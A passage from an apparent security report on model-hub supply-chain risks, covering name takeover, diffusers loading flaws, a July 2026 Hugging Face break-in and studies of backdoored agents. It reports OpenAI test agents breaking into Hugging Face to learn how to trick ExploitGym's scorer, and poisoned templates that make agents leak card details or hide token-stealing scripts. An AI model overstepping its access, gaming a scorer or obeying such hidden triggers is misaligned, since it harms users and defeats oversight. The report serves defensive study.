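This example assumes that 5% of infected computers hold a token and that the attacker uses a tenth of the tokens. A replaced model that infects 600 computers, the middle estimate for the fake Privacy Filter, would then lead to three more hijacked accounts, and the infection would keep spreading. One that infects 20 computers, the low estimate, would lead to an average of 0.1, and the infection would soon die out. No such chain is known to have happened on a model hub.

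Software usually finds a model by its account name and model name, so if a stranger registers an abandoned name, old programs may fetch the stranger's files. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Adapters are especially exposed to both problems. An adapter repository usually contains only the added modules and the name of the base model, which the software fetches separately. Someone who took over that name could therefore affect adapters made years earlier, whereas a fine-tuned model normally has its own copy of the weights and would be unaffected. Repairing the base repository would also repair the adapters, unless users had already saved the infected files.

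### Flaws in the loading software

A flaw in a common library can expose people who chose their models carefully and left the safety settings on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three serious flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating and similar models. Zafran Security found the flaws and published the details on 27 July 2026. The library checked a repository for custom code and loaded that code in separate steps, so a crafted repository could pass the check and still run a program. This put users at risk even if they had never turned on *trust_remote_code*.

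Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month, though many of these come from automated systems that install it repeatedly. Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version on 1 May, almost three months before Zafran published its findings. Anyone who had updated by July was safe from the variants Zafran had identified. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, the main library for loading language models, and Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it.

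The article reports no attack that used these flaws, but they affect how to count exposure. The surveys in earlier sections treated a model without custom code, or a user who refuses such code, as safe from this route. That assumption was wrong in an older version of diffusers, even though the models had not changed.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Someone who could change files on the hub's own servers could infect popular models under their genuine names. The break-in of July 2026 came closer to this than any other known case, but there is no sign that it went that far.

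Besides stealing credentials, the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company checked that its published software packages and container images were clean. It replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

At first, Hugging Face did not know whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes later findings that the intruder had opened five customer datasets, apparently connected with two cybersecurity tests, ExploitGym and CyberGym. The only customer records it read were technical data about searches on the dataset server.

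OpenAI, whose test agents carried out the intrusion, publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The break-in is weak evidence of what a criminal would do with the same access, because these agents had no reason to spread malware. A criminal with working credentials might have tried to replace a popular model with an infected one, and the damage would have depended on how soon Hugging Face noticed.

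### Agents that act on a hidden instruction

An agent can act on a hidden instruction itself, by sending a file, making a payment or changing a program. Huang and colleagues installed backdoors that made a simulated assistant delete files, change a bank password or transfer money. Before attempts to remove them, the backdoors worked almost every time.

Fogel and colleagues tested poisoned chat templates on agents in 3,868 simulated tasks. In one set of tests, when the trigger was present, a Mistral model carried out the attacker's instruction in 61% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 69% and a Qwen3 model in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. In most cases where Qwen3 did not carry out the instruction, it either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning before it could act; it did not identify the attack as malicious.

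The defences that came with the tests did little because the template's instruction bypasses them. In a second set of tests, one defence cut the Mistral model's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

The researchers also tried two widely used agent programs. In the first, an agent shopped in a mock online store. When card details came up at checkout, the hidden instruction made it send the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server. The agent then completed the purchase normally, so the buyer would have seen nothing unusual. The agent sent the details in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it.

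The second agent wrote software. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", it did the work but also added a link to an outside script without telling the developer. Anyone who later opened the application ran the script, which stole login tokens from their browser. The victims were the application's users, who may never have heard of the infected model.

Such an attack could harm many more people than those who downloaded the model. If ten developers each published two applications containing the script and each application had 500 users, a model usually counted as having ten victims would have exposed 10,000 people. Removing the model from the hub or the developers' computers would not remove the script from the applications.

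Outside the laboratory, the evidence goes no further than the timdedid campaign, which nobody has confirmed to have succeeded.
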